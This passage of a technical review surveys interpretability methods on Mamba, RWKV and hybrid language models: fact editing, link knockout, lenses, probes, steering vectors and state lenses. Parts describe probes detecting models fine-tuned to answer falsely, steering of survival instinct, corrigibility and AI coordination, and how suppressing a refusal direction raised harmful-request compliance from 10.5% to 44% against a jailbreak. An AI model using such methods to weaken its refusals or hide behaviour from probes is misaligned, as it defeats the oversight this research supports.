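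The formula was right more than half the time for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba-2.8b and 11 in Pythia-2.8b. In both models, it worked badly for relations with many possible answers. Both architectures therefore seem to make some facts about a subject available in the same simple form. But the method reads the residual stream at one token, so it doesn't show whether Mamba's recurrent state contains the fact or how long the fact would stay there.

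### Why a single link is hard to cut in Mamba

Information about Michael Jordan still has to get from his name to the end of the prompt. In a transformer, attention knockout blocks this route by setting the attention weight from the last token to the name to zero. Mamba has no attention weights, but its update is linear, so an experimenter can calculate how much an earlier token *k* contributes to a later readout.

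Subtracting this amount should remove token *k* from the readout. But when Sharma and colleagues tried it, Mamba-2.8b could often still use the token. The short convolution had already mixed token *k* into the inputs of the next three tokens, which wrote some of the same information to the state. Removing the copied information exactly is difficult because each convolution's output passes through a nonlinear function that mixes the contributions of four tokens.

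Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blunter method. In windows of ten layers, they replaced token *k*'s input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This prevented both the convolution and the recurrence in those layers from passing anything specific about token *k* to later tokens. They did this for 700 facts.

Blocking the subject did the most damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name such as "Eiffel Tower", and in layers 43 to 48, where information about the subject apparently moves toward the end of the prompt. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "professionally played", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in early and middle layers. The method can't isolate what the last token reads, because it also cuts off every token in between.

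### Mamba Knockout

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, went back to cutting individual links between tokens. For Mamba-1, they set one token's contribution to another to zero, although some information would still leak through the convolution. For Mamba-2, they rewrote the layer in its attention form and set entries in the resulting matrix to zero. They cut each link in nine neighbouring layers at once and tested 672 facts that all the main models knew.

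The leak can be quite direct. In the example "Beats Music is owned by", the word "by" comes three words after "Music". If each word is one token, the convolution at "by" still covers "Music", so information can pass from "Music" to "by" even when the link through the state is cut.

Even so, cutting the links from the subject to the last token clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' failed attempt, since an incomplete block can make an answer less likely without preventing it. In both versions of Mamba, the effect was strongest about 70% of the way through the layers, which is around layer 45 in a 64-layer model. That is within the range Sharma and colleagues found with their coarser method. GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral showed a similar dependence on the subject in fairly late layers.

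Other links differed between architectures:

- GPT-2 relied on the words expressing the relation mainly in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later layers.
- Nearly all the transformers depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it was. The Mamba models did not.
- In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer, often to nearly 1. This did not happen in Mamba-2 or the transformers.

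The last result is strange, and Endy and colleagues do not explain it. The cut removes what a layer writes for the current token and immediately reads back, so this contribution must normally lower the probability of the right answer. Most of the effect came from the last layer.

They also used Mamba's decay rates to find which channels carry the subject. Cutting the links only in the third of channels with the slowest decay had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third had very little effect. This would be expected if slow channels carry information between tokens. But they ranked the channels using only the fixed part of each decay rate, and how much a channel retains also depends on the step size at each token. Endy and colleagues describe the result as correlational.

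Mamba-2 may also differ from Mamba-1 in how it learns from examples in its prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2026) studies function vectors, which are internal vectors that represent a task the model has picked up from such examples, such as naming a country's capital. It finds that they are mainly in attention and Mamba layers, and that they matter more when the task draws on facts in the weights than when the answer is in the text. It suggests that Mamba-2 learns from examples by some other mechanism.

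### Editing weights and editing state

If an experimenter uses ROME to make Mamba place the Space Needle in Paris, clearing the recurrent state doesn't undo the edit, because the edit is in the weight matrix *W*. If a user instead writes, "In this story, the Space Needle is in Paris," the new location is only in the text and the recurrent state, so there is nothing in *W* to correct with ROME.

The success of ROME on Mamba is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could find or remove something in the recurrent state. ROME starts from a known subject, a known answer and a token at which the relevant key reliably appears. By contrast, a request to reply in French may influence every token of a conversation, and an investigator looking for an unknown persistent goal wouldn't know which behaviour to search for. The test prompts were also very short. In "Michael Jordan professionally played",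 the state has to carry the subject for only two words, so the results are little evidence of what survives for 10,000 tokens.

Weights and state interact at the output matrix. This matrix takes as input what the layer reads from its state, multiplied by the gate, so editing the matrix could in principle change how the model responds to something in the state. An experimenter might edit it to stop a stored request for French from affecting one layer's output. But the edit would apply in all conversations, the request would remain in the state, and the other 63 layers would still read their own states.

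There appears to be no published ROME or MEMIT experiment on a hybrid as of December 2026. One difficulty would be choosing where to edit. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) removed the upper layers of Qwen3.5-9B, a 32-layer hybrid, and tested the rest. Scores on benchmarks that draw on general knowledge rose gradually as they kept more layers, but the ability to look up a word in the prompt appeared suddenly when they included one particular attention layer. With 24 layers, the model kept 94% of its lookup performance, after adjusting for guessing, but only 47% of its benchmark performance. Those benchmarks also test reasoning, so the gradual rise doesn't prove that facts are spread over many layers.

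Researchers have, however, changed the carried state of hybrid models without editing their weights. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B the instruction "Answer only in French", then kept either the KV cache or the recurrent state and discarded the other. With only the cache, the models could say that the requested language was French, but they replied to ordinary questions in English. With only the recurrent state, they replied in the requested language 70 to 80% as often as the intact models. When the models had to look up a value in a short list, the cache alone worked better, and the recurrent state alone was useless.

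Discarding half of the carried state puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one prompt with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the value from the first prompt in the language requested by the second. So a hybrid model can keep an instruction in its cache, and even report it correctly, while the recurrent state determines whether the model follows it.

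The division varies among hybrids. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. The step from "Alice" to "garden" happened mostly in the attention layers. But when the researchers replaced the state of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with one that held a different fact, the answer shifted toward that fact in four of seven hybrids. The swap multiplied the odds of the new answer by 1.3 to 2.7. A factor of 2.7 would raise an answer's probability from 10% to 23%, a much smaller change than a typical ROME edit produces.

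## Probes, lenses and steering vectors tried on recurrent models

Editing a fact with ROME requires knowing the fact in advance. To find out what a model is computing, or to change its behaviour in one conversation, researchers usually apply probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors to its activations instead. Most of these tools for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV almost unchanged, because they use the residual stream, which all these models have. For the same reason, most of the results provide little information about the recurrent state.

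### What each tool needs from a model

Since *h* already stands for the recurrent state, write *r*ₗ for the residual stream vector after layer *l*. Each layer computes a block output *F* and adds it:

*r*ₗ₊₁ = *r*ₗ + *F*ₗ₊₁

In a transformer, *F* depends on the cache, and in Mamba it depends on the layer's state. The tools below work either way.

| Tool | What it needs | What a good result shows |
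|---|---|---|
| Lens | Layers that add to one stream, and the model's own output matrix | Which next tokens the model favours partway up the stack |
| Probe | Activations with known labels | The activations contain the property in a simple form |
| Steering vector | Examples of a behaviour and of its opposite | Adding the direction changes the behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large sample of activations | Directions that recur across texts, many of them interpretable |

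Methods that cut the links between tokens, such as attention knockout, need more adaptation, as the work on Mamba Knockout showed.

The residual stream at one token contains information about that token and whatever the layers have just read out of their states, but not what the layers store without reading out at that token. A probe on the residual stream at token 500 could therefore miss an earlier request to reply in French, even though the request is still in the state and affects token 501.

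### The tuned lens

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, ran one of the earliest broad tests of these tools on recurrent models. They began with two lenses. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and converts a middle layer's vector directly into token probabilities. This often works badly, because middle layers don't represent information in quite the form that the output matrix expects. The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix *A*ₗ and an offset *b*ₗ for each layer:

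logit lens: *N*(*r*ₗ) *U*

tuned lens: *N*(*A*ₗ *r*ₗ + *b*ₗ) *U*

*N* is the model's final normalization step and *U* is its output matrix. Training adjusts *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ to make the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models, with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4 model. At every layer, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

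Unlike the other models, Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the bottom of the stack and vectors into tokens at the top, so a lens on its earliest layers mostly returns the input token. Paulo and colleagues think this is also why Mamba's lenses had a higher perplexity than those of the other models at the same relative depth.

A lens shows only candidates for the next token. If a model is about to answer in French, a lens would probably show French words in layers below the top one, but not the request that led to them. The next section covers a newer variant, the Jacobian lens.

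### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

The next test was whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Mamba-2.8b on each of eleven tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They did the same with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text as this version of Mamba.

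The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. They tested only on questions that Alice and Bob would answer differently. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that followed Bob's answers would score lower.

Depending on the type of probe, the average over the eleven tasks was 0.71 to 0.78 in Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 in the transformer. (The paper's summary lists one transformer average as 0.52, but its task-by-task results give 0.71.) The models therefore still represented the correct answer in many cases where they stated a false one.

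Probe scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Mamba, the probes scored about 0.98 on sentiment but no better than chance on modular addition and squaring, and the transformer's probes failed on the same two tasks. Labels also mattered. One method that looks for a truth direction without labels scored 0.71 when it learned from Alice prompts alone, but 0.54 when it learned from Alice and Bob prompts together. An investigator who doesn't know when a model is truthful would have to work with a mixture like the second.

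Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect the false mode without showing the detector any examples of it. They recorded the probes' outputs at all layers for easy Alice questions and measured how far each new case was from this pattern. The detector separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba, slightly below the transformer's 0.81 to 0.85. It scored 0.82 to 0.995 on addition in Mamba, but only about 0.6 on science questions. This test is closer to a search for an unknown behaviour than the other probe tests, although the detector might partly have picked up the different name in the prompt.

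### Steering vectors for seven behaviours

For steering, Paulo and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues had developed on Llama 2. It starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows a certain behaviour. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The steering vector for a layer is a difference between two averages:

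*v*ₗ = mean of *r*ₗ with the behaviour − mean of *r*ₗ without it

The researchers measured both averages at the letter of the chosen answer. They then multiplied *v*ₗ by a number between −3 and 3, added the result to the residual stream, and recorded how the probability of the behaviour changed.

The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preferring immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat and versions of Mamba-2.8b, RWKV-5 7B and BTLM-3b that the researchers had fine-tuned for chat.

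Steering vectors often had somewhat smaller effects in recurrent models than in transformers, contrary to the expectation that a compressed state would make recurrent models easier to steer. The largest change in Mamba was about 15 percentage points, for survival instinct, compared with 20 in the transformer BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. RWKV-5 also responded less than Llama 2 to some of the vectors, but more consistently. In Llama 2, stronger steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

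Paulo and colleagues chose the layer with the strongest effect separately for each multiplier, so using one layer for all of them would usually have given a weaker effect. The test measured the probability of a single letter, so it can't show whether a steered behaviour would last through a long reply.

### Steering the recurrent state

Steering vectors also work on recurrent states. State steering averages a layer's state over examples that show a behaviour, subtracts the average over examples that don't, and adds the resulting vector to the state. In Mamba-2.8b, this vector has 81,920 numbers per layer.

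State steering changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV-5. Combining it with residual steering usually had a slightly larger effect than residual steering alone, but always less than the sum of the two separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination was slightly weaker than residual steering alone.

Paulo and colleagues suggest that residual steering and state steering overlap because residual steering already changes the state. When an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream, the layers above use the altered stream to update their states, so steering those states directly may largely repeat the same change. The combined effect of two interventions in the same direction can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects if the model's answer is already close to its limit.

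The researchers also used state steering on free text. They subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half the difference to RWKV-5's state before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. As with cache steering, a single edit was enough, because a recurrent layer carries a changed state forward.

The French story doesn't show how long the edit itself lasted, because the first French words would have made the model more likely to continue in French even if the change in the state had faded. It is also a single example, reported without a success rate. Other examples show that the vector's strength matters. A vector for text-message style produced a chatty message at full strength, but only "U ok?" at double strength.

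### A refusal direction in four kinds of model

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a transformer refuses a harmful request. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) looked for a similar direction in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers and shared attention layers. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as the transformers for comparison.

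They estimated the direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The numbers can't be compared directly between models, because each model learns its own coordinates. Llama's direction was almost at right angles to Falcon-Mamba's. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran the same prompts through both models and looked for the rotation *R* that best matched one set of activations to the other:

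choose *R* to minimize ‖*R X*₁ − *X*₂‖, with *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*

The matrices *X*₁ and *X*₂ hold the two models' activations, with one column per prompt. The condition on *R* ensures that *R* preserves all lengths and angles. A more flexible map could stretch the space and make the activations appear to match when they don't.

A probe trained to detect harmful prompts in Llama also worked in Falcon-Mamba after rotation. In a stricter test, Bosco and Srinivasan held out each category of prompts in turn, fitted the probe and the rotation on the rest, and tested on the held-out category. The rotated probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95. In the hardest category, discrimination, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. When the researchers matched each prompt with the wrong partner, the rotated probe's score fell to 0.33.

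Interfering with the rotated direction also affected behaviour, raising the share of harmful requests that Falcon-Mamba answered from 10.5% to 44.0%. Interfering with the model's own direction raised it about as much, while a random direction had no such effect. The effect was less specific to the rotated direction in RWKV-6, where a random direction raised the share from 3% to 32% and the rotated direction raised it to 55%.

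Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the models share one representation of refusal, but the rotation test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A rotation can turn any single direction into any other. If both models separate harmful from harmless prompts, matching their activations prompt by prompt will tend to line up the two directions, whatever else the models have in common. The rotated probe would then do poorly on the same categories as the model's own probe, which is the pattern Bosco and Srinivasan cite as evidence. The results do show that all these models have a usable direction for refusal, and that the direction from one model can help investigators find it in another. With only a few labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba, the direction carried over from Llama detected 74% of harmful prompts, compared with 63% for one estimated from those labels alone, at the same false-alarm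 rate.

### Harm at the step size and the block output

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested which parts of a Falcon-Mamba layer reveal that a prompt is harmful. They used harmful and harmless prompts with matching sentence structures, so a probe using only surface features scored 0.54.

| Part of the layer | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Step size Δ | 0.95 |
| *B* (what the layer writes) | 0.79 |
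| *C* (how it reads the state) | 0.78 |
| Block output | 0.99 |

The high score for Δ suggests that the layers adjust how strongly they write to their states when a prompt is harmful, but refusal doesn't seem to depend on this adjustment. When the researchers replaced Δ with the same average value at every token, a probe still detected harm perfectly at the block output, and the model refused 96% of harmful requests instead of 92%, although the test covered only 24 replies. In Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiment, by contrast, changing Δ at ten tokens largely determined whether Mamba-2 remembered the number.

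A perfect probe score also doesn't guarantee that there is a behaviour to steer. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model that rarely refuses, a probe detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, but strengthening the refusal direction never produced refusals without making the text incoherent.

### Why the place of estimation matters

Bosco and Srinivasan tested steering on Falcon-Mamba using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, which worked 98% of the time. When a probe flagged the prompt as harmful, they added the refusal direction to the block outputs of eight layers throughout the reply. This reduced the jailbreak's success rate to about 5%, which was no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe flagged a prompt, so the experiment is useful mainly as evidence about the refusal direction.

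The steering direction worked only when the researchers estimated it from the block output. It then reduced the jailbreak's success rate to 6%, whether they added it to the block output or to the residual stream. When they estimated the direction from the residual stream and applied it at the same strength, Falcon-Mamba's replies broke down into repetitive text, and the automatic judge counted every reply as a successful attack.

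In Falcon-Mamba, it didn't matter where the researchers added the vector, which makes sense because the layer adds its block output to the residual stream, and adding a vector just before or just after that step gives the same sum. The place did matter in RWKV-6, which has a further computation in between. Its refusal direction worked when they added it to the output of the part that mixes information across tokens, but had no effect when they added it after the whole layer.

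A plausible reason for the difference in estimation is that the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts includes their topics and wording as well as whatever triggers a refusal. The block output contains only what one layer computed.

Bosco and Srinivasan's appendix shows that this rule depends on steering strength, although they present it as general. In Llama-3.1-8B, a weak push along the direction from the residual stream lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 27.5% to 7.5% without damaging the text. Paulo and colleagues also took their steering vectors from the residual stream and got moderate effects. Directions taken from the block output seem to work over a wider range of strengths.

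### The part that bypasses the state

None of this shows that the recurrent state contains the refusal signal. A Mamba layer's readout is the sum of *C*ₜ · *h*ₜ, which comes from the state, and *D* *x*ₜ, which bypasses it. Bosco and Srinivasan state that in Falcon-Mamba the newly written part of the block output is *D* *x*ₜ. If so, much of the clearest signal they found comes from the part of the layer that carries nothing forward to later tokens.

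The experiment behind this statement supports a weaker claim. Steering *D* *x*ₜ alone lowered the jailbreak's success from 100% to 17.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 13% to 43%. Because the layer adds the two parts together, adding a vector to either one gives the same total. The test therefore shows that steering at this point can produce refusals. Finding out where the signal normally comes from would require measuring or replacing each part separately.

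They also describe *D* *x*ₜ as carrying no information from other tokens, which is true only within the recurrence. The input *x*ₜ has already passed through the short convolution, which mixes in the three previous tokens. It also comes from the residual stream, which includes what lower layers have read from their own states. The signal in *D* *x*ₜ at layer 30 could therefore come from layer 10's recurrent state.

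### Scaling a bottleneck in Mamba

Steering can also amplify existing activations instead of adding a direction. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for places where a model forces too much information through too few activations. In Mamba-130M, their measures pointed to layer 20 of 24. They selected the 668 of that layer's 768 "activation subspaces" that varied most with the updates that Δ controls. Each subspace appears to be a single entry in the layer's activation vector. They then set each selected subspace to zero in turn to measure how much next-token prediction worsened. They multiplied by 5 the 435 whose removal hurt prediction most, and by 2 another 155 whose removal made little difference.

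The researchers chose these factors once for each model, using general text, and reused them for every task. The conference abstract gives an average improvement of 8.27% across five models and six benchmarks, which cover question answering, reasoning, instruction following and long texts.

Several of the figures are inconsistent. The full paper gives the same average for seven models. It reports an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba but a largest gain of only 17.5%, on an instruction-following benchmark where another of its tables shows no gain. One long-context test cut every text to 256 tokens, and even the unmodified Mamba-130M scored 100%.

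The method also scales 590 of the layer's 768 entries, or 77%, so it doesn't isolate a narrow channel. But Mohan and colleagues found that scaling random entries or other layers lowered accuracy, so the choice of entries had some effect. They also trained a modified Mamba without the bottleneck, and it did better on long texts, but they made seven changes at once and didn't test them separately. They didn't try to change any particular behaviour, so the study is at best evidence that rescaling activations can improve a model's general performance.

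### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

With probes and steering vectors, the researcher chooses which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is instead meant to identify whatever a model represents. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and is trained to reconstruct the vector from them while keeping most of them at zero. Each feature then tends to respond to something specific, such as closing brackets or words about medicine.

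Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens, and recorded that correlation.

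The best match between Pythia and Mamba features had an average correlation of 0.74. Wang and colleagues repeated the search between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from different random weights, which gave 0.76. Retraining only the autoencoders on the same Pythia gave 0.81, so switching to Mamba lowered the score only slightly more than retraining Pythia did. Individual neurons, however, showed almost no similarity between the architectures. Matching features appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually had its match around layer 10 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

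The comparison with the second Pythia slightly favours Mamba, because searching 24 layers instead of 12 covered twice as many features. More importantly, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one word, digit or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The similarity is best established for features that depend mainly on the current token and so don't require memory.

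Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report an even closer match. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens and classed 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature. They scored a pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted scores above 0.35 as aligned, a cutoff they chose after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41.

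Even the best-matched pair was therefore active together on only 41% of the tokens where either feature was active. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would reach 33% by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no chance baseline, and without one the figure of 99.98% means very little.

Both studies analysed the residual stream, but two models could have very similar features there and still store information about earlier tokens in completely different ways.

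### When removing a probe's direction proves nothing

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers often remove the probe's direction *w* from the activations while the model runs:

*r*′ = *r* − (*r* · *w*) *w*, where *w* has length one

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that information is usually still in the model after researchers try to remove it. They are therefore not justified in concluding that the model needed the information if it then fails at its task, or that it didn't if nothing changes.

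Suppose a model stores the same number *y* twice, as the vector (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first entry. Removing the direction the probe reads leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry. The model fails if it was using the first entry, even though *y* is still available, and continues as before if it was using the second, even though it depends on *y*.

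Jiang trained small transformers, Mamba models and classic recurrent networks on tasks such as parity, the light-switch problem described earlier. In a four-layer Mamba, a probe classified the count as odd or even with 98.7% accuracy. After Jiang removed the direction this probe used, a newly trained probe reached 98.8%. Across the three tasks and five architectures, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its original value in 58 of 60 runs.

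In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing one direction reduced its accuracy by almost a third, although a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. In the parity models, removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 5%.

A better test is to remove one direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can find the information. The experimenter then compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. In this test, Mamba-130M lost 89% of its above-chance accuracy on parity and Pythia-160M lost 71%. Removing random directions caused losses of less than 3%, so both models had relied on the information after all.

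Even this test has limits. Jiang removed up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in the two pretrained models, but a new probe still did better than chance in most runs. Results also varied widely between runs. In one small Mamba, removing 23 directions left nothing for a linear probe to find, but the model still solved the task. It may have stored the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

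The layer where a probe works best can be a poor place to intervene. On the bracket task, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at layer 23, but removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the direction at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points.

Mamba's software also makes it easy to save the wrong vector. A Mamba block returns its output and the residual stream separately, before adding them, so an experimenter who saves only the returned residual stream gets the vector from one block earlier. If the experimenter then edits the stream after the addition, the probe and the edit apply to different vectors. The discrepancy was about 31% of the vector's length in the middle layers and over 90% at both ends of the stack.

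Jiang's experiments removed information from the residual stream, not from the recurrent state. Even if an experimenter removes every trace of the request for French from the residual stream after layer 10, the recurrent states of layers 1 to 10 still contain whatever was stored there, and those layers can read it out again at the next token.

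## Reading and editing the recurrent state directly

An investigator has to read a layer's recurrent state itself, not just the layer's output, to find out whether a request for French is still in that state. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) developed a lens that does this for Mamba. It turns a layer's state into a ranking of vocabulary words and also supplies directions for editing the state. It extends the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced for transformers earlier that year.

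### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens tends to show the answer before the model has worked it out, because it learns to match the model's final prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward. Their new lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", and "red" only in higher layers.

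The new lens relies on derivatives instead of training. Imagine raising one number in the residual stream after layer 20 by a tiny amount and recording how every number in the model's final vectors changes. Repeating this for each number in turn gives a matrix of sensitivities, known as a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues computed such matrices for 1,000 texts and averaged them:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*Z* / ∂*r*ₗ(*t*), over tokens *t* and texts

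Here *r*ₗ(*t*) is the residual stream after layer *l* at token *t*, and *Z* is the sum of the model's final residual vectors over all tokens. A change at token *t* can't affect earlier tokens, so only the final vectors at *t* and later contribute. To read a layer, the lens multiplies its vector by this matrix and then applies the model's own normalization *N* and output matrix *U*:

Jacobian lens: *N*(*J*ₗ *r*ₗ) *U*

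In a single text, the matrix depends on what the model is doing with a concept there. Averaging over many texts shows which words a vector generally tends to make the model produce, now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses this average mathematically and describes what it shows as short-range predictions of a small number of concepts. Something that will affect the text only much later may therefore be hard to see in the average.

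The lens also gives every vocabulary word a direction at each layer, which experimenters can use to edit the residual stream. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the correct new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

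### When a readable concept has no effect

Gurnee and colleagues also found concepts that the lens could read even though a particular task didn't depend on them. They gave the model Spanish passages and four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and noticing a switch to another language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four.

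They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model named the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

A concept is readable if a lens ranks its word highly, persistent if it remains readable at later tokens, and used if changing it changes what the model computes later. If a model is asked to write in French, a lens might rank "French" highly, and replacing it with "German" might change how the model describes its instructions without changing the language it writes in. Afendulev and colleagues found a similar split in hybrids between reporting an instruction and following it.

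### From the residual stream to the state

Gurnee and colleagues remark that a transformer's residual stream doesn't need to carry information forward, because attention does. Mamba carries information forward mainly in its recurrent state. Wang and Reid had already applied the lens to models that loop through their layers, in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). For Mamba, they asked how the final vectors respond to small changes in a layer's state *h*.

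A change in the state can affect the output in two ways. The layer reads the state out at the current token, and it also keeps part of the state for the next token, where the change can have further effects. Wang and Reid therefore built two versions of the lens:

full-path: *J*ᶠᵘˡˡ = average of ∂*Z* / ∂*h*(*t*)

readout-only: *J*ʳᵉᵃᵈ = average of (∂*Z* / ∂*y*(*t*)) *C*ₜ

As before, *y* is the layer's readout and *C*ₜ sets how the layer reads its state. The readout-only version excludes effects that pass through the same layer's later states, but it still includes effects on later tokens that pass through higher layers.

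The full-path version can be calculated by starting at the last token and working backward:

*E*ₜ = *e*ₜ + *E*ₜ₊₁ *A*ₜ₊₁

Here *e*ₜ is the effect through the readout at token *t*, *E*ₜ is the total effect, and *A*ₜ₊₁ is what the layer retains at the next token. Suppose a number in the state has an effect of 1 through each of three readouts. If the layer retains 90% of the number per token, its total effect at the first token is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the layer retains only 20%, the total is 1.24. The full-path lens gives more weight to the parts of the state that last.

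Neither version includes *D* *x*ₜ, the part of the readout that bypasses the state, so any concept the lens finds is encoded in the state. Tests on the block output couldn't establish this. But Wang and Reid read the state after the current token has updated it, so the concept may have arrived only at that token. Reading the state just before the update gave broadly the same results, except on a spelling task where the correction enters the state at the misspelled word's last token.

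The state lens is much larger than the original lens. Mamba-2 has 655,360 state values per layer and 2,560 values in the residual stream, so the matrix for a single layer has about 1.7 billion entries, more than half the model's number of weights. Wang and Reid fitted the lens on 1,000 Wikipedia texts, each cut to 128 tokens, so effects that appear only thousands of tokens later don't contribute to it.

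### Recovering known concepts

To test the lens, Wang and Reid used six sets of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues, with known intermediate concepts that the model should compute before answering. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, these are 21 and 42. Wang and Reid recorded the best rank each concept reached at any layer, then calculated the share of concepts that ranked in the top *k* for every *k* from 1 to 100. The score is the area under the resulting curve on a logarithmic scale, divided by the maximum possible area.

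For one concept with best rank *k*, the score is roughly 1 − log₁₀(*k*) / 2. A rank of 1 scores 1, a rank of 10 scores 0.5, and a rank of 100 or lower down the list scores 0. An average of 0.5 could mean that every concept ranked tenth, or that half ranked first and the rest fell outside the top 100. The score measures how well the lens finds the concept, not whether the model answers correctly.

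| Prompts | Mamba-2, residual stream | Mamba-2, state | Mamba-2, both | Pythia, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.470 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.063 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.008 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.377 |

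The state gave a better reading than the residual stream on all six sets. Wang and Reid also scaled the two lens outputs to the same length and added them, and the sum beat both separate readings on five sets. The gain was largest for multi-step questions, so the two readings must often find different concepts there. When the researchers shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens, the score fell from 0.557 to 0.021 on multi-step questions and from 0.795 to 0.164 on order of operations. The high scores therefore don't come merely from searching 63 layers for a good rank.

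However, the state's lead is partly due to the Jacobian lens reading the residual stream poorly. On order of operations, the older logit lens scored 0.647 on that stream, compared with 0.460 for the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on the multilingual and poetry prompts, possibly because Mamba-2's sensitivities vary a lot between contexts, which makes their average less informative. Matrices from different texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 at layer 0, compared with 0.54 at layer 56, but Wang and Reid did not show that this variation causes the low scores. Their state lens still beat the logit and tuned lenses on all six sets.

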